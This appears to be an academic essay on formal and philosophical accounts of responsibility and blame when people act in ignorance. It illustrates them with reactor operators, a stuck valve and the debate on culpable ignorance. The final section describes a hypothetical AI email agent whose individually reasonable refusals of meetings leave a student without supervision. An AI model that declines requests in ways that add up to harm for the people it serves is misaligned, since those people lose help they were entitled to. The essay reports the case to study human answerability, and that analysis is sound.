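Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, and the degree is 1. Similarly, suppose a reactor operator enters the wrong temperature for a batch whose ingredients are contaminated, and either fault alone would have ruined it. The right temperature would have saved the batch only if the ingredients had also been clean, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

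Knowledge plays no part in this first measure. To bring it in, Chockler and Halpern use the person's epistemic state just before acting, which is the set of situations the person considers possible, with a probability for each. The person may be unsure of the facts, of how the world works, or of both. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over these situations:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

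"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

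A marksman who was wrongly certain of having blanks would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. Under this measure, such certainty is a complete excuse, however carelessly the marksman reached it, unless the evaluator calculates blame from better beliefs than the marksman's own.

### Three epistemic states for one doctor

Chockler and Halpern discuss that replacement using the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug. The patient had high blood pressure, and the doctor did not know that the drug is dangerous for people with that condition. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor's degree of blame depends on which epistemic state the formula uses.

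The doctor's actual state included no possible situation in which the drug kills, so the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the medical literature documents the side effect well, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high in the state the doctor would have had after doing so. The third candidate is the doctor's state after the death, when the doctor thinks it more likely that the drug can kill. The degree of blame is again higher than in the actual state.

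Suppose that three patients in ten have high blood pressure and that the drug kills every patient with the condition. A doctor who prescribed the drug after reading the literature, but without testing the patient, would have a degree of blame of 0.3. If a test had also shown that the patient had high blood pressure, the degree would be 1. To argue for a degree of 1, the lawyer therefore has to show that the doctor should have both read the literature and tested the patient. The same two steps apply to an operator who didn't know what a wide-open valve means and never opened the screen that showed the valve was open.

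Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of the three states as relevant, and they leave it to the lawyer to convince the court which one should count.

### A stuck valve

Suppose a relief valve has opened and should have shut again, and the control room has a lamp like the one at Three Mile Island, which looks the same whether the valve is shut or stuck open. The operator knows this and knows that the valve sticks 2 percent of the time. Doing nothing causes damage only if the valve is stuck, and closing a backup valve would prevent the damage. The operator does nothing, and the valve turns out to be stuck.

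If the valve is stuck, the damage depends entirely on the operator's inaction, so the degree of responsibility is 1. If the valve is shut, there is no damage and the degree is 0. On the evidence of the lamp alone, the degree of blame is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

Now suppose that the control room also has a gauge, which the operator did not look at. It reads high in 90 percent of cases when the valve is stuck and in 5 percent of cases when it is not, and it was reading high at the time. If the investigators count that reading as attainable, they must update the probability:

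(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

A second, independent gauge that also read high would raise it to 0.0162 / 0.01865, or about 0.87.

| Information the investigators attribute to the operator | Degree of blame |
|---|---|
| The lamp | 0.02 |
| The lamp and one high reading | 0.27 |
| The lamp and two independent high readings | 0.87 |
| The outcome | 1 |

The operator did the same thing in every row, but the degree of blame rises more than fortyfold between the first row and the third because investigators have changed their minds about what the operator could have known. An error about the gauges matters too, because if both take their signal from one sensor, the second reading adds no information and the figure stays at 0.27.

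The figure of 0.27 also relies partly on hindsight, because investigators know that the gauge was reading high and an operator deciding whether to look did not. If failing to look counts as an action in its own right, the damage depended on it only if the valve was stuck and the gauge would have revealed this. Before looking, the probability of both was 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018. An operator whose job included reading the gauge every few minutes has little ground to object to 0.27, but for one with no particular reason to look, 0.018 is a fairer measure of the risk of not looking.

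An operator who knows more can receive a higher degree of blame for the same action. The crew at Three Mile Island took a lamp to mean that the valve had shut. An operator who was certain of this would have a degree of blame of 0, while a colleague who understood the lamp's limits and did the same thing would have 0.02. Calculating blame from attainable awareness removes the first operator's advantage, provided that someone had taught the operators what the lamp measured.

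### Knowing how to prevent the outcome

In other theories, blame depends on whether the person could have prevented the outcome. The logicians Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao first proposed a definition with no knowledge requirement. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), a person is blamable if the outcome occurred and the person had a strategy to prevent it. Their example is a grandfather whom police arrested after a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed a younger cousin. The grandfather never intended the death, but he could have prevented it by locking up the gun.

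Naumov and Tao added knowledge to their formal theory of blame in a second paper, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), because of cases like this one. A self-driving truck approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car, but its brakes have failed. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and realizes that it is not slowing down. She can avoid a collision by either slowing down or accelerating, but which of the two will work depends on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and they collide, although accelerating would have saved her.

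The driver had a strategy to prevent the collision and did not use it, so she is blamable under the first definition. The second definition also requires that she knew how to prevent it. This means that one course of action would have averted the collision in every state she could not tell apart from the real one. No such action existed, so she is not blamable under the second definition. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio, and could work out that it should accelerate, would be blamable for slowing down.

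Applied to the stuck valve, the same definition has a harsher result.

| What the person cannot tell | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is going fast | Slow down: safe | Accelerate: collision |
| The truck is going slowly | Slow down: collision | Accelerate: safe |
| The relief valve is shut | Close the backup: safe | Leave the plant alone: safe |
| The relief valve is stuck | Close the backup: safe | Leave the plant alone: damage |

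Closing the backup valve works in both states, so the operator knew how to prevent the damage and is blamable for it. This holds even though there was no sign of danger and nobody could have learned from the lamp that the valve was stuck (Moses and Shamo, Corollary 2). The definition requires knowledge of a remedy but not awareness of the problem.

One principle in Naumov and Tao's logic partly justifies this result. A person who is blamable for an outcome knew beforehand that they would be blamable if it occurred. The valve's operator could have reasoned in advance, "If this plant is damaged because the valve is stuck, I could have stopped it by closing the backup." This gives the operator some protection, but not much if they could say the same about dozens of other valves.

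If a machine has a reliable stop button, an operator who knows about the button will be blamable for every accident that pressing it would have prevented. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, using the example of a self-driving car on a highway. The car has a 0.001 percent risk of an accident at its current speed and no risk if it stops in a parking lot. If it keeps driving normally and has an accident, it is responsible under the usual definition, because it could have stopped.

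The definition can also be too lenient, because it requires a remedy that is certain to work. Suppose the backup valve jams one time in a thousand. No action by the operator then prevents the damage in every possible case, so the operator is not blamable for leaving the plant alone, even after two high readings have made damage very likely. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a medical adviser choosing among treatments that leave a patient with a 55, 30 or 10 percent chance of dying. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so under this definition an adviser who picks the worst one is not responsible.

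### Knowingly causing the outcome

The logician Jan Broersen used a different notion, "knowingly doing", to formalize the guilty states of mind that criminal law distinguishes. Roughly, a person knowingly brings about an outcome if their action produces it in every state they cannot tell apart from the real one. The valve's operator did not knowingly cause the damage because, for all they knew, the valve was shut and leaving the plant alone would be harmless.

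Broersen's notion and Naumov and Tao's therefore give opposite answers about the valve. Broersen's requires certainty that the action would cause harm, while Naumov and Tao's requires certainty that an alternative would avoid it. Neither answer changes when the gauges read high, because two high readings still leave a 13 percent chance that the valve is shut. An operator who ignored both gauges would not have knowingly caused the damage, though most people would call them reckless. To capture recklessness, a definition needs to represent how likely the harm was.

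The two approaches are still related. Naumov and Tao (2021) proved in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* that one can define being blamable in terms of "seeing to it" that something happens, but not the other way round.

### Awareness of danger and the cost of acting

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure leaves out intentions and alternative actions. They accept that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that judging the decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) build the alternatives into the measure in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

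They first ask how much more likely the action a made the outcome than an alternative a′ would have. If the alternative would have made the outcome at least as likely, this difference, δ, is set to 0. They then reduce it if the alternative was more costly:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The final score is the highest figure that any alternative gives. The score includes cost because of a case in which Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction makes Tom's avoidable death certain, but people don't usually blame Bob.

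Closing the backup valve also interrupts production and takes the relief valve out of service until someone reopens the line. Suppose these effects cost 5 units, the damage would cost 100, and N is 10. The operator's blameworthiness for the damage is then half the increase in probability, or 0.01 with the lamp alone, 0.13 with one high reading and 0.43 with two.

This score fits the valve case better than a yes or no, because an operator with hardly any sign of danger scores close to zero. But it doesn't show when the operator should have acted. When the operator has only the lamp to go on, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2 units, compared with 5 for closing the backup valve. An operator who does nothing has therefore made the better choice, but still gets a positive score. After one high reading, the expected loss from doing nothing rises to 27, and closing the valve is clearly better.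 Douer and Meyer's reasonableness score reflects this change because it compares expected benefits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure leaves out how bad the damage would be, and they describe the weight given to cost as somewhat subjective.

Gladyshev and colleagues offer three other ways to account for risk. A person might be responsible for letting the probability of harm exceed a fixed limit, for not keeping it as low as possible, or for increasing it. In each case, the person must have known of an action that would have avoided this. An operator who took a foolish risk could therefore be responsible even if no harm occurred.

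The first option requires a number, and they point out that laws against endangering people usually don't supply one. The second would require the operator to close the backup valve every time. Under the third, the car that keeps to its normal speed is not to blame, but this option suits supervisory control poorly, because there the danger often comes from the machine and the operator's job is to reduce it. An operator who ignores two high readings has not increased the risk, which was already 87 percent. The medical adviser who picks the worst treatment also escapes blame, because the patient had a 60 percent chance of dying without any treatment.

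It seems right, then, for a theory of blame to consider the operator's awareness of danger and the drawbacks of needless action, as well as whether the operator knew how to prevent the harm. An important exception is when the plant's procedures tell operators to close the backup valve whenever the relief valve has opened. An operator who knew that procedure would not need any further sign of danger, because whoever wrote it would already have weighed the risk against the drawbacks of acting. Without such a procedure, a rule that ignored danger would push operators to stop the plant constantly, which has dangers of its own.

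### Earlier chances and lost memory

An accident often develops over hours, and an operator who can do nothing at the end may have had a good chance to prevent it earlier. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) hold someone responsible if, at any moment in the history of an event, that person had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome. The strategy must be "uniform", meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two states the person can't tell apart.

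This requirement is weaker than it looks, because the strategy only has to succeed from the state the person was actually in. The driver in the truck case could have followed the uniform strategy of accelerating regardless of the truck's speed. This would have worked at the truck's actual speed, so she is responsible under the 2019 definition, even though she could not have known to accelerate. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe responsibility as having been able to prevent the outcome given one's knowledge, but their formal condition can be met even when the person could not have identified the right strategy.

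Their strategies are also memoryless, which can make a person seem less capable than they are. Suppose an operator must press a button exactly once, and the screen looks the same before and after. A real operator would remember having pressed it, but an operator following a memoryless strategy must either press whenever the screen looks like that or never press.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, allow for people who lose information along the way. They work backwards from the safe endings to find the moments at which a person knew how to reach one. A moment qualifies in either of two ways:

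- One action leads to a safe ending, or to another qualifying moment, from every state the person cannot tell apart from the present one.
- Every available action leads there from the present state, so it doesn't matter what the person does.

Someone is "epistemically responsible" for a bad outcome if any moment on the way to it qualified.

The second rule covers temporary confusion. Suppose an operator can save a reactor by diverting the coolant and then closing the right valve. Diverting the coolant blanks the screens for five minutes, after which they show which valve to close. During those five minutes, an operator who forgot why the screens were blank might think that the power had failed and that nothing could be done. But no button has any effect in that time. Naumov and Tao would say that the operator knew from the start how to save the reactor, despite this confusion. Without the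 second rule, an operator who chose not to divert the coolant would not be responsible.

Because the definition covers earlier moments, operators can also be responsible for an outcome after forgetting about the problem that caused it. Suppose an operator sees the cooling valve at 90 percent and knows that starting the standby pump would solve the problem, but then an alarm from another vessel makes them forget about it. They are epistemically responsible for the overheating because they knew how to prevent it just before the alarm, even though by the end they had no idea that anything was wrong. This is reasonable if they put off an easy task for no reason, but harsh if the other alarm was more urgent, because the definition does not take into account why they waited.

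Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, proved that, under one standard definition of causation, people's actions caused an outcome exactly when those people had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. Their running example is a car with an obstacle detector, a driving assistant that can brake and a distracted human driver. If the assistant fails to brake and the driver carries on, the driver's action is a cause of the collision, and the driver had a strategy to prevent it, namely braking. Both statements are true whether or not the driver saw the obstacle, so the theorem links causation with control but leaves knowledge as a separate question.

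### Believing that one could have avoided responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) counts a person as responsible for an outcome only if their action caused it and they believed they could have avoided responsibility for it by acting differently. The belief condition is met if the person believed that another action would make the outcome less likely, or that it would leave the outcome equally likely but make them less likely to be its cause.

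The second way covers people who think the harm is inevitable. Suppose an operator is certain that a faulty controller is about to release a tank of chemicals into a river, and opens the tank by hand first. The operator's action doesn't change the probability of pollution, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers rejects a similar result for a firing squad whose members all expect the others to shoot, because it would leave nobody responsible for the death. Under Beckers's definition, the operator is responsible because they could have chosen not to be the one who released the chemicals.

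Beckers gives the probability of the outcome priority over the probability of causing it, because people could otherwise avoid responsibility by making harm more likely. In one example, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. The second thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first will turn on his switch, which would set off the bomb. The second assassin makes the explosion certain by turning on his own switch. He is plainly responsible, even though the bomb is wired so that turning on his switch lowers the probability that his choice will be a cause of the explosion from 60 percent to 40 percent.

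For the valve, the first way is enough, because an operator who thought there was a 2 percent chance that it was stuck also believed that closing the backup valve would make damage less likely. Calling this operator responsible is less severe than it sounds, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which would also depend on matters such as the drawbacks of acting. An operator who was certain that the valve was shut would not be responsible. Beckers introduces the epistemic condition as a requirement that the person should have been able to foresee the result, which suggests attainable awareness, but the formal definition uses what the person actually believed.

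### Levels of awareness and the choice of epistemic state

Each of the formal definitions requires some part of situation awareness, though none mentions it. An operator who saw the gauge's high reading (level 1) but did not know what it meant (level 2) would still put the chance of a stuck valve at 2 percent. Chockler and Halpern's figure of 0.27 therefore assumes that the operator has level 2 awareness and a fairly exact grasp of probability.

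| Definition | What the person must know or believe | Level of awareness | Operator who had only the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | How likely each situation is, and what the action would do in it | All three | Degree of blame 0.02 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | How much each action changes the chance of harm | Level 3, for all the options | 0.02, reduced for cost |
| Naumov and Tao | One action that is sure to prevent the harm | Level 3, for that action only | Blamable |
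| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | Which states look different, so that a strategy can treat them differently | Level 1 | Responsible |
| Beckers | That another action would make the harm, or causing it, less likely | Level 3, as a comparison | Responsible |
| Broersen | That the action is sure to cause the harm | Level 3, for the action taken | Did not knowingly cause the damage |

Level 3 appears most often because blame concerns what a person's choices would lead to. Tests of situation awareness mostly measure whether an operator can project what will happen if they do nothing, whereas Naumov and Tao's definition depends on projecting what an intervention would achieve. An operator could therefore do badly on such a test and still have known how to prevent the accident.

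None of these definitions specifies which epistemic state is the right one to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor too lazy to read a drug's warnings by the probabilities the doctor should have had, not by the doctor's actual beliefs. They would also reject a drunk driver's own estimate of the chance of an accident. They say that their definition works with whatever probabilities seem most appropriate, but the formula gives a result for any set of probabilities, so it cannot be used to choose among them.

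Definitions without probabilities leave the same choice open, because someone has to decide which states the person could tell apart. Suppose that closing the backup valve would wreck the plant if the relief valve had shut properly, and that a second screen shows the relief valve's true position. An operator who has not opened the screen cannot tell the two states apart and has no action that is safe in both. If the investigators treat the screen as seen, the operator counts as having known what to do and is blamable, but if they treat it as unseen, the operator is in the same position as the driver who didn't know the truck's speed.

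## Whether blame should follow actual or attainable awareness

The formal definitions leave open whether blame should follow actual or attainable awareness. Philosophers who write about culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that is the person's own fault, have long disagreed on this question.

### Three operators who miss the same fault

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each supervise a reactor at a different plant. In each reactor the cooling pump starts to fail, and the computer opens the cooling valve from 50 percent to 90, which hides the effect. For the next twenty minutes, starting the standby pump would prevent any harm. None of the three starts it, and at each plant the vessel overheats and a burst pipe scalds a technician.

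Ana's control room shows only the temperature, which stays at 80 degrees. Ben's system includes the valve reading in a list of 300 values, which he has to scroll through while dealing with alarms from other vessels. Carla's screen shows the valve reading in large figures beside the temperature. Her shift is quiet and she knows what a reading of 90 means, but she does not think to look.

None of the three was actually aware that the pump was failing. The main theories of culpable ignorance imply the following verdicts on them, assuming that none of the three did anything wrong earlier.

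| What blame requires | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly doing wrong | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| That the person should and could have known | Not to blame | Depends what else he had to do | To blame |
| A lack of proper concern for others | Not to blame | Probably not to blame | To blame only if not looking shows that she didn't care |

The theories agree about Ana and disagree most about Carla.

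### The case for actual awareness

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy hold that blame always traces back to something a person did while believing it was wrong. Their case rests largely on fairness. Levy argues that we can blame people only for failing to do what we could reasonably have expected of them, and that we can expect only what they could have done by reasoning from their own beliefs. During those twenty minutes, nothing in Carla's mind gave her a reason to look at the valve, so she could have looked only by luck.

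Zimmerman set out the main argument in 1997. In the reconstruction by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it leads to a regress, which would run like this for Carla:

1. Carla did not know that the pump was failing, so she did not know that it was wrong to carry on. She is to blame for carrying on only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. People cannot choose at will what to believe. Carla is therefore to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance resulted from something else she did or failed to do, such as not looking at the valve reading.
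3. Failing to look is an omission like any other. She is to blame for it only if she knew at the time that she ought to look, or if she is to blame for not knowing that.
4. The check had slipped her mind, so the search moves further back, perhaps to her failure to set a timer when the shift began. She is to blame for that only if she knew that she ought to set one, and so on.

Carla is blameless unless the chain reaches a moment when she consciously believed that she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, from the Greek word for acting against one's own judgment.

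Zimmerman and Levy think that people seldom neglect a precaution while judging that they ought to take it, so most blame for ignorance would be mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen emphasizes how hard it is, even for the person involved, to tell whether they acted against their judgment or first talked themselves out of it. Investigators might learn from a plant's log that an operator skipped a check, but not that the operator believed at the time that skipping it was wrong. If Rosen is right, they will hardly ever be entitled to blame anyone for a missed reading.

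Most philosophers think it is too lenient to blame people only when they were aware of doing wrong. This standard would also let people escape blame by never asking themselves whether they were doing wrong. An operator who thought about a check and put it off could be blamed, while one who had stopped thinking about checks could not. Levy and Zimmerman, who defend the standard, accept that it conflicts with many ordinary judgments and conclude that those judgments need revising.

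Other philosophers keep the requirement of awareness but weaken it. Some say that a belief counts even if the person is not thinking about it. Carla, for example, would have said, if asked, that she should check the valve every ten minutes. Zimmerman replies that a belief a person is not thinking about plays no part in the reasons for which they act. Rik Peels disagrees. Someone who decides to go to the park because they need a break may also be acting on the belief that the park is pleasant, without thinking about it. This reply gives strong support for blaming an operator who reads a novel while knowing, without thinking about it, that she is on watch. The support is weaker in Carla's case, because her belief about the ten-minute check seems to have had no influence on her.

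Philip Robichaud weakens the requirement differently. Drivers do not usually think they are obliged to test their brake lights before every trip, but they may think it would be a good idea. Robichaud argues that this is enough to make a driver blameworthy if the lights fail and someone dies. Levy objects that when people have adequate reasons both to act and not to act, trivial influences determine what they do. Robichaud's version still has a practical advantage for operators, because they think "I haven't looked at the cooling for a while" much more often than "I am now doing wrong", and are more likely to admit to it.

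### Tracing ignorance to an earlier fault

Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy can still blame an ignorant operator for an earlier choice. In 1983, Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Suppose Carla switched off a reminder that sounded every ten minutes because it annoyed her, though she believed this was wrong because it might make her miss something dangerous. Her later ignorance would then result from a knowing fault. Ben would be in a similar position if he had taken on a colleague's vessels for extra pay, believing this was wrong because he could not keep track of them all. Even Ana might be, if she had noticed weeks earlier that her valve display was missing and knowingly neglected her duty to report it.

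Zimmerman thinks Carla is to blame for the scalding as well only if she foresaw that particular consequence. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think foreseeing a general type of consequence is enough, such as missing a warning and somebody getting hurt. The general version suits supervisory control better, because nobody can list every accident that might follow from switching off a reminder. But it needs some limit, since almost any shortcut could lead to "something bad".

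Fischer and Tognazzini also think that a person can be responsible for a consequence they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not foresee it. Daniel Miller argues that this conflicts with the principle that blameless ignorance excuses, because a person can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. If Carla had blamelessly failed to realize what might follow from switching off the reminder, she would be excused under the principle but might be blamed under the foreseeability standard. That standard therefore bases blame partly on attainable awareness rather than actual awareness.

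Manuel Vargas presents a different problem for tracing. In his example, a schoolboy named Jeff decides to imitate the boys who treat people badly and have more success with girls. Years later, he is rude and inconsiderate when he lays off his employees. Vargas thinks that we naturally blame the adult Jeff, although the schoolboy could not reasonably have foreseen how he would treat them. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that, in each of Vargas's cases, either the person is not to blame or the right type of consequence was foreseeable. They argue that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

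Operators acquire habits in much the same way. If senior colleagues taught Ben as a trainee that a steady temperature means all is well, he may have had no reason to foresee harm. If he adopted the habit himself to finish his rounds sooner, he could have foreseen that he would miss things. Tracing does have one advantage for investigators, because switching off a reminder or accepting extra vessels may leave a record, though what the operator foresaw at the time usually will not.

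### The capacity to know

Tracing does not help when there was no earlier fault. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but a dispute about the children's behaviour keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. She is fond of the dog and could not have predicted the dispute.

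Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, describe the puzzle in such cases. Many of these people are responsible according to common sense, although they seem to have lacked both awareness and control. Nelkin and Rickless think there is usually an earlier fault, because a person can be aware of doing something that risks forgetting. Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller think no earlier fault is necessary, and that someone can be to blame for an unwitting failure simply because they should and could have known better.

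*A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, a draft by Rudy-Hiller, develops this view through an example of Rosen's. A surgeon forgets to check a patient's chart and orders type B blood for the patient, whose type is A. Rosen argues that she is blameless unless she knowingly neglected a precaution at some point. Rudy-Hiller replies that she controlled whether she remembered, provided that she had the ability to remember and a fair opportunity to use it. The regress then stops at the forgotten check.

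This approach also lets investigators presume that a normal adult had the ability and the opportunity, then look for evidence to the contrary. Rudy lists three kinds: a mental impairment, a record of failing in similar situations, and circumstances that interfered, such as the surgeon's exhaustion during her third consecutive 12-hour shift. Carla has no such evidence in her favor. Ben can point to the alarms, and Ana had no opportunity. Even when the presumption holds, Rudy considers someone who does wrong in ignorance less blameworthy than someone who does it knowingly.

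Levy's main objection is that people do not control whether they notice or remember something. They can direct their attention, but only if it occurs to them to do so. Suppose an excellent operator notices a change as plain as Carla's within twenty minutes 95 percent of the time. Over 40 such changes, this operator will miss two on average, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. We should therefore expect even an excellent operator to miss one eventually.

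Defenders of the capacity view reply that it is reasonable to expect people to use an ability they have shown in the past if nothing now prevents them. This expectation is sound as a prediction, since the operator will probably notice on any given occasion. But it does not identify anything the operator should have done differently when they failed to notice.

Rudy-Hiller later accepted much of this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a revised view from 2019 adds two requirements. The person must have been aware of the risk that their attention or memory would fail, and must have known how to guard against it. Carla would meet both if she knew that quiet shifts made her mind wander and that a timer would help. A new operator on a first quiet night might not know either of these things.

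It is also difficult to establish what someone could have noticed. Sher asks whether the person would have noticed in a suitable range of similar situations, while Clarke looks at how the person performed in similar past situations. Both methods depend on which situations count as similar. Carla might notice a wide-open valve 95 percent of the time on an ordinary day shift, but only 60 percent after three uneventful hours at night. An investigator who used the day-shift figure for an incident on such a night would overestimate what she could have known.

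### Whether ignorance shows a lack of care

Some philosophers base blame on quality of will, meaning the attitude to others that a person's action shows. Most of them still require the person to know the relevant facts, but Angela Smith does not. In her view, forgetting a friend's birthday can be blameworthy because it can show that the birthday did not matter to you. Similarly, an operator who never checks the valve because they consider injured technicians "somebody else's problem" would be to blame for the scalding, despite knowing nothing about the pump.

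This fits the common intuition that careless operators are worse than unlucky ones. But caring people also forget things. Matthew Talbert, who himself thinks that blame depends on quality of will, warns that forgetting or failing to notice something often tells us little about what a person values. He adds that people tend to see ill will where there is none, especially after seeing the harm. He thinks the urge to blame someone like Alessandra may be a mistake.

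Some evidence counts against that explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that when ordinary people judged cases of forgetting, they mainly considered whether the person had had an adequate opportunity to remember, and gave less weight to how much the person cared. This puts common opinion closer to the capacity view, though common opinion could be wrong.

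William FitzPatrick instead holds that ignorance is culpable if it results from an intellectual vice, such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better, given their abilities and opportunities. Levy objects that overconfident people see no reason to check, so we cannot reasonably expect them to. FitzPatrick answers by going back to the choices that made them overconfident, which raises the problems of tracing again.

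An investigator who bases blame on a vice such as complacency also needs evidence of it from outside the accident. Calling Carla complacent just because she missed the reading would be the circular reasoning that Dekker criticized. Weeks of skipped checks would be better evidence.

### What "attainable" can mean

The capacity view comes closest to judging operators by attainable awareness. But "could have known" can mean several things, some of which have little to do with blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. He has watched for signs but somehow missed them. He could have studied the property records at the municipal office beforehand, but ordinary prudence does not require walkers to do that.

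In another version, Ed's backpack contains a detailed map of the property lines, but he does not know it is there. He could have found it just by opening the pack, yet he is not at fault. Conversely, an expert entrusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something extremely difficult to find out. Rosen concludes that blame depends on what a person had a duty to know, which can be more or less than what was easy to know.

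For an operator, the first requirement is that the information was there. Ana had nothing that would have distinguished a failing pump from a healthy one. But the presence of information is not enough. A valve reading on a screen that nobody had told Ana about would be like the map in Ed's backpack.

"Could have known" may also refer either to this operator or to a competent colleague. Suppose Carla had never learned what a wide-open valve means. A competent colleague would have understood the reading, but she could not. As with the inexperienced anaesthetist, any fault would lie in an earlier decision, either her employer's to put her in charge or her own, if she had skipped the training or hidden her lack of it. Now suppose instead that Carla has an unusually good ear and could have recognized the failing pump by its sound. She had no duty to listen for it unless her employer had relied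 on that skill. The job can require the awareness a competent colleague would have, but Carla's own abilities limit how far others can blame her for falling short of that standard.

Time and workload matter most in Ben's case. If he needs six seconds to find and judge each of his 300 values, checking them all takes 30 minutes. The fault leaves him only 20, so even with nothing else to do, he would reach the valve in time only two times in three. If alarms take up half his time, a full check takes an hour and his chance falls to one in three. Although Ben could have known any one of the values, he could not have kept up with all 300. As with the unmanageable stream of approval requests, whoever set the workload is a better candidate for blame. That would change if something had pointed him to the valve, such as a call from a technician who had heard the pump grinding.

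Even with time to spare, an operator does not have to make every possible search. Rudy describes Jill, who learns by telephone that a child coming to a party is severely allergic to nuts, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake. She could have painted a huge warning sign above the oven, but a reasonably careful person would not do that. Rudy still blames her for forgetting. For an operator, a search is reasonable if a procedure requires it or a sign of trouble calls for it. It may also be reasonable if the effort is small compared with the harm the search might prevent, although an operator can make only so many searches in an hour, even easy ones.

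Philosophers distinguish duties of inquiry, which require people to look for information, from norms of awareness, which require them to notice or remember it. A duty of inquiry might require an operator to open the cooling screen every ten minutes, and a norm of awareness might require the operator to notice if the valve opens too far. Operators have more control over whether they meet a duty of inquiry, and a log can show whether they did. An employer who wants to hold operators to account fairly should therefore tell them what to look at and how often, and give them enough time to do it.

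Finally, the fact that an operator could have known about a fault with a better display does not justify blaming the operator, unless the operator caused the problem, for instance by removing the valve reading from the screen. Whoever designed or bought the display may be to blame instead, but that depends on what they knew or could have known. A designer may have forgotten something just as innocently as Carla did.

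Blaming an operator for not knowing is therefore fair only if the information was available, that operator could have understood it, there was time to reach it, and there was a duty or a good reason to look. Ana's case fails the first condition and Ben's fails the third. Carla's meets all four, but Levy's objection still counts in her favour because she did not choose her lapse of attention. One lapse in a careful record deserves little blame. She would deserve more if she had ignored a required check because she no longer took it seriously, and more still if she had remembered the check but put it off for no good reason.

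Attainable awareness determines whether an operator can be to blame at all. How severe the blame should be depends in large part on actual awareness, particularly whether the operator knew they needed to look. Criminal law makes a related distinction between negligence and recklessness.

### Answering for an AI agent without fault

A person can also owe an explanation for harm without being to blame for it. Baum and colleagues argue that this is true of someone who sets an AI agent's limits in advance. Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, more than she can sensibly approve one by one.

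Instead, she practises what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, she writes down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she reviews what it did and revises these instructions. Suppose the agent declines several meetings with students over a week. Each refusal makes sense by itself, because the slot was taken or the request came late, but together they leave a student without supervision.

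Baum and colleagues hold that the group leader must answer to the student, even if she gave adequate instructions and could not have foreseen the harm. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. It is strict because it does not depend on fault. She might reply that the refusals were justified, that she has an excuse, or that the agent did not cause the problem, or she might simply apologize. She becomes open to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

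The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. They had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader may have had no chance to stop a particular refusal, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm.

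Blame should depend on what the group leader knew or could have known, but she owes an answer either way. Several people can also owe a full answer for the same harm. If the agent failed to follow adequate instructions, Baum and colleagues would require an answer from the company that provided it, and the group leader would owe no less. The demand seems reasonable because the student may have no other way to find out what happened.

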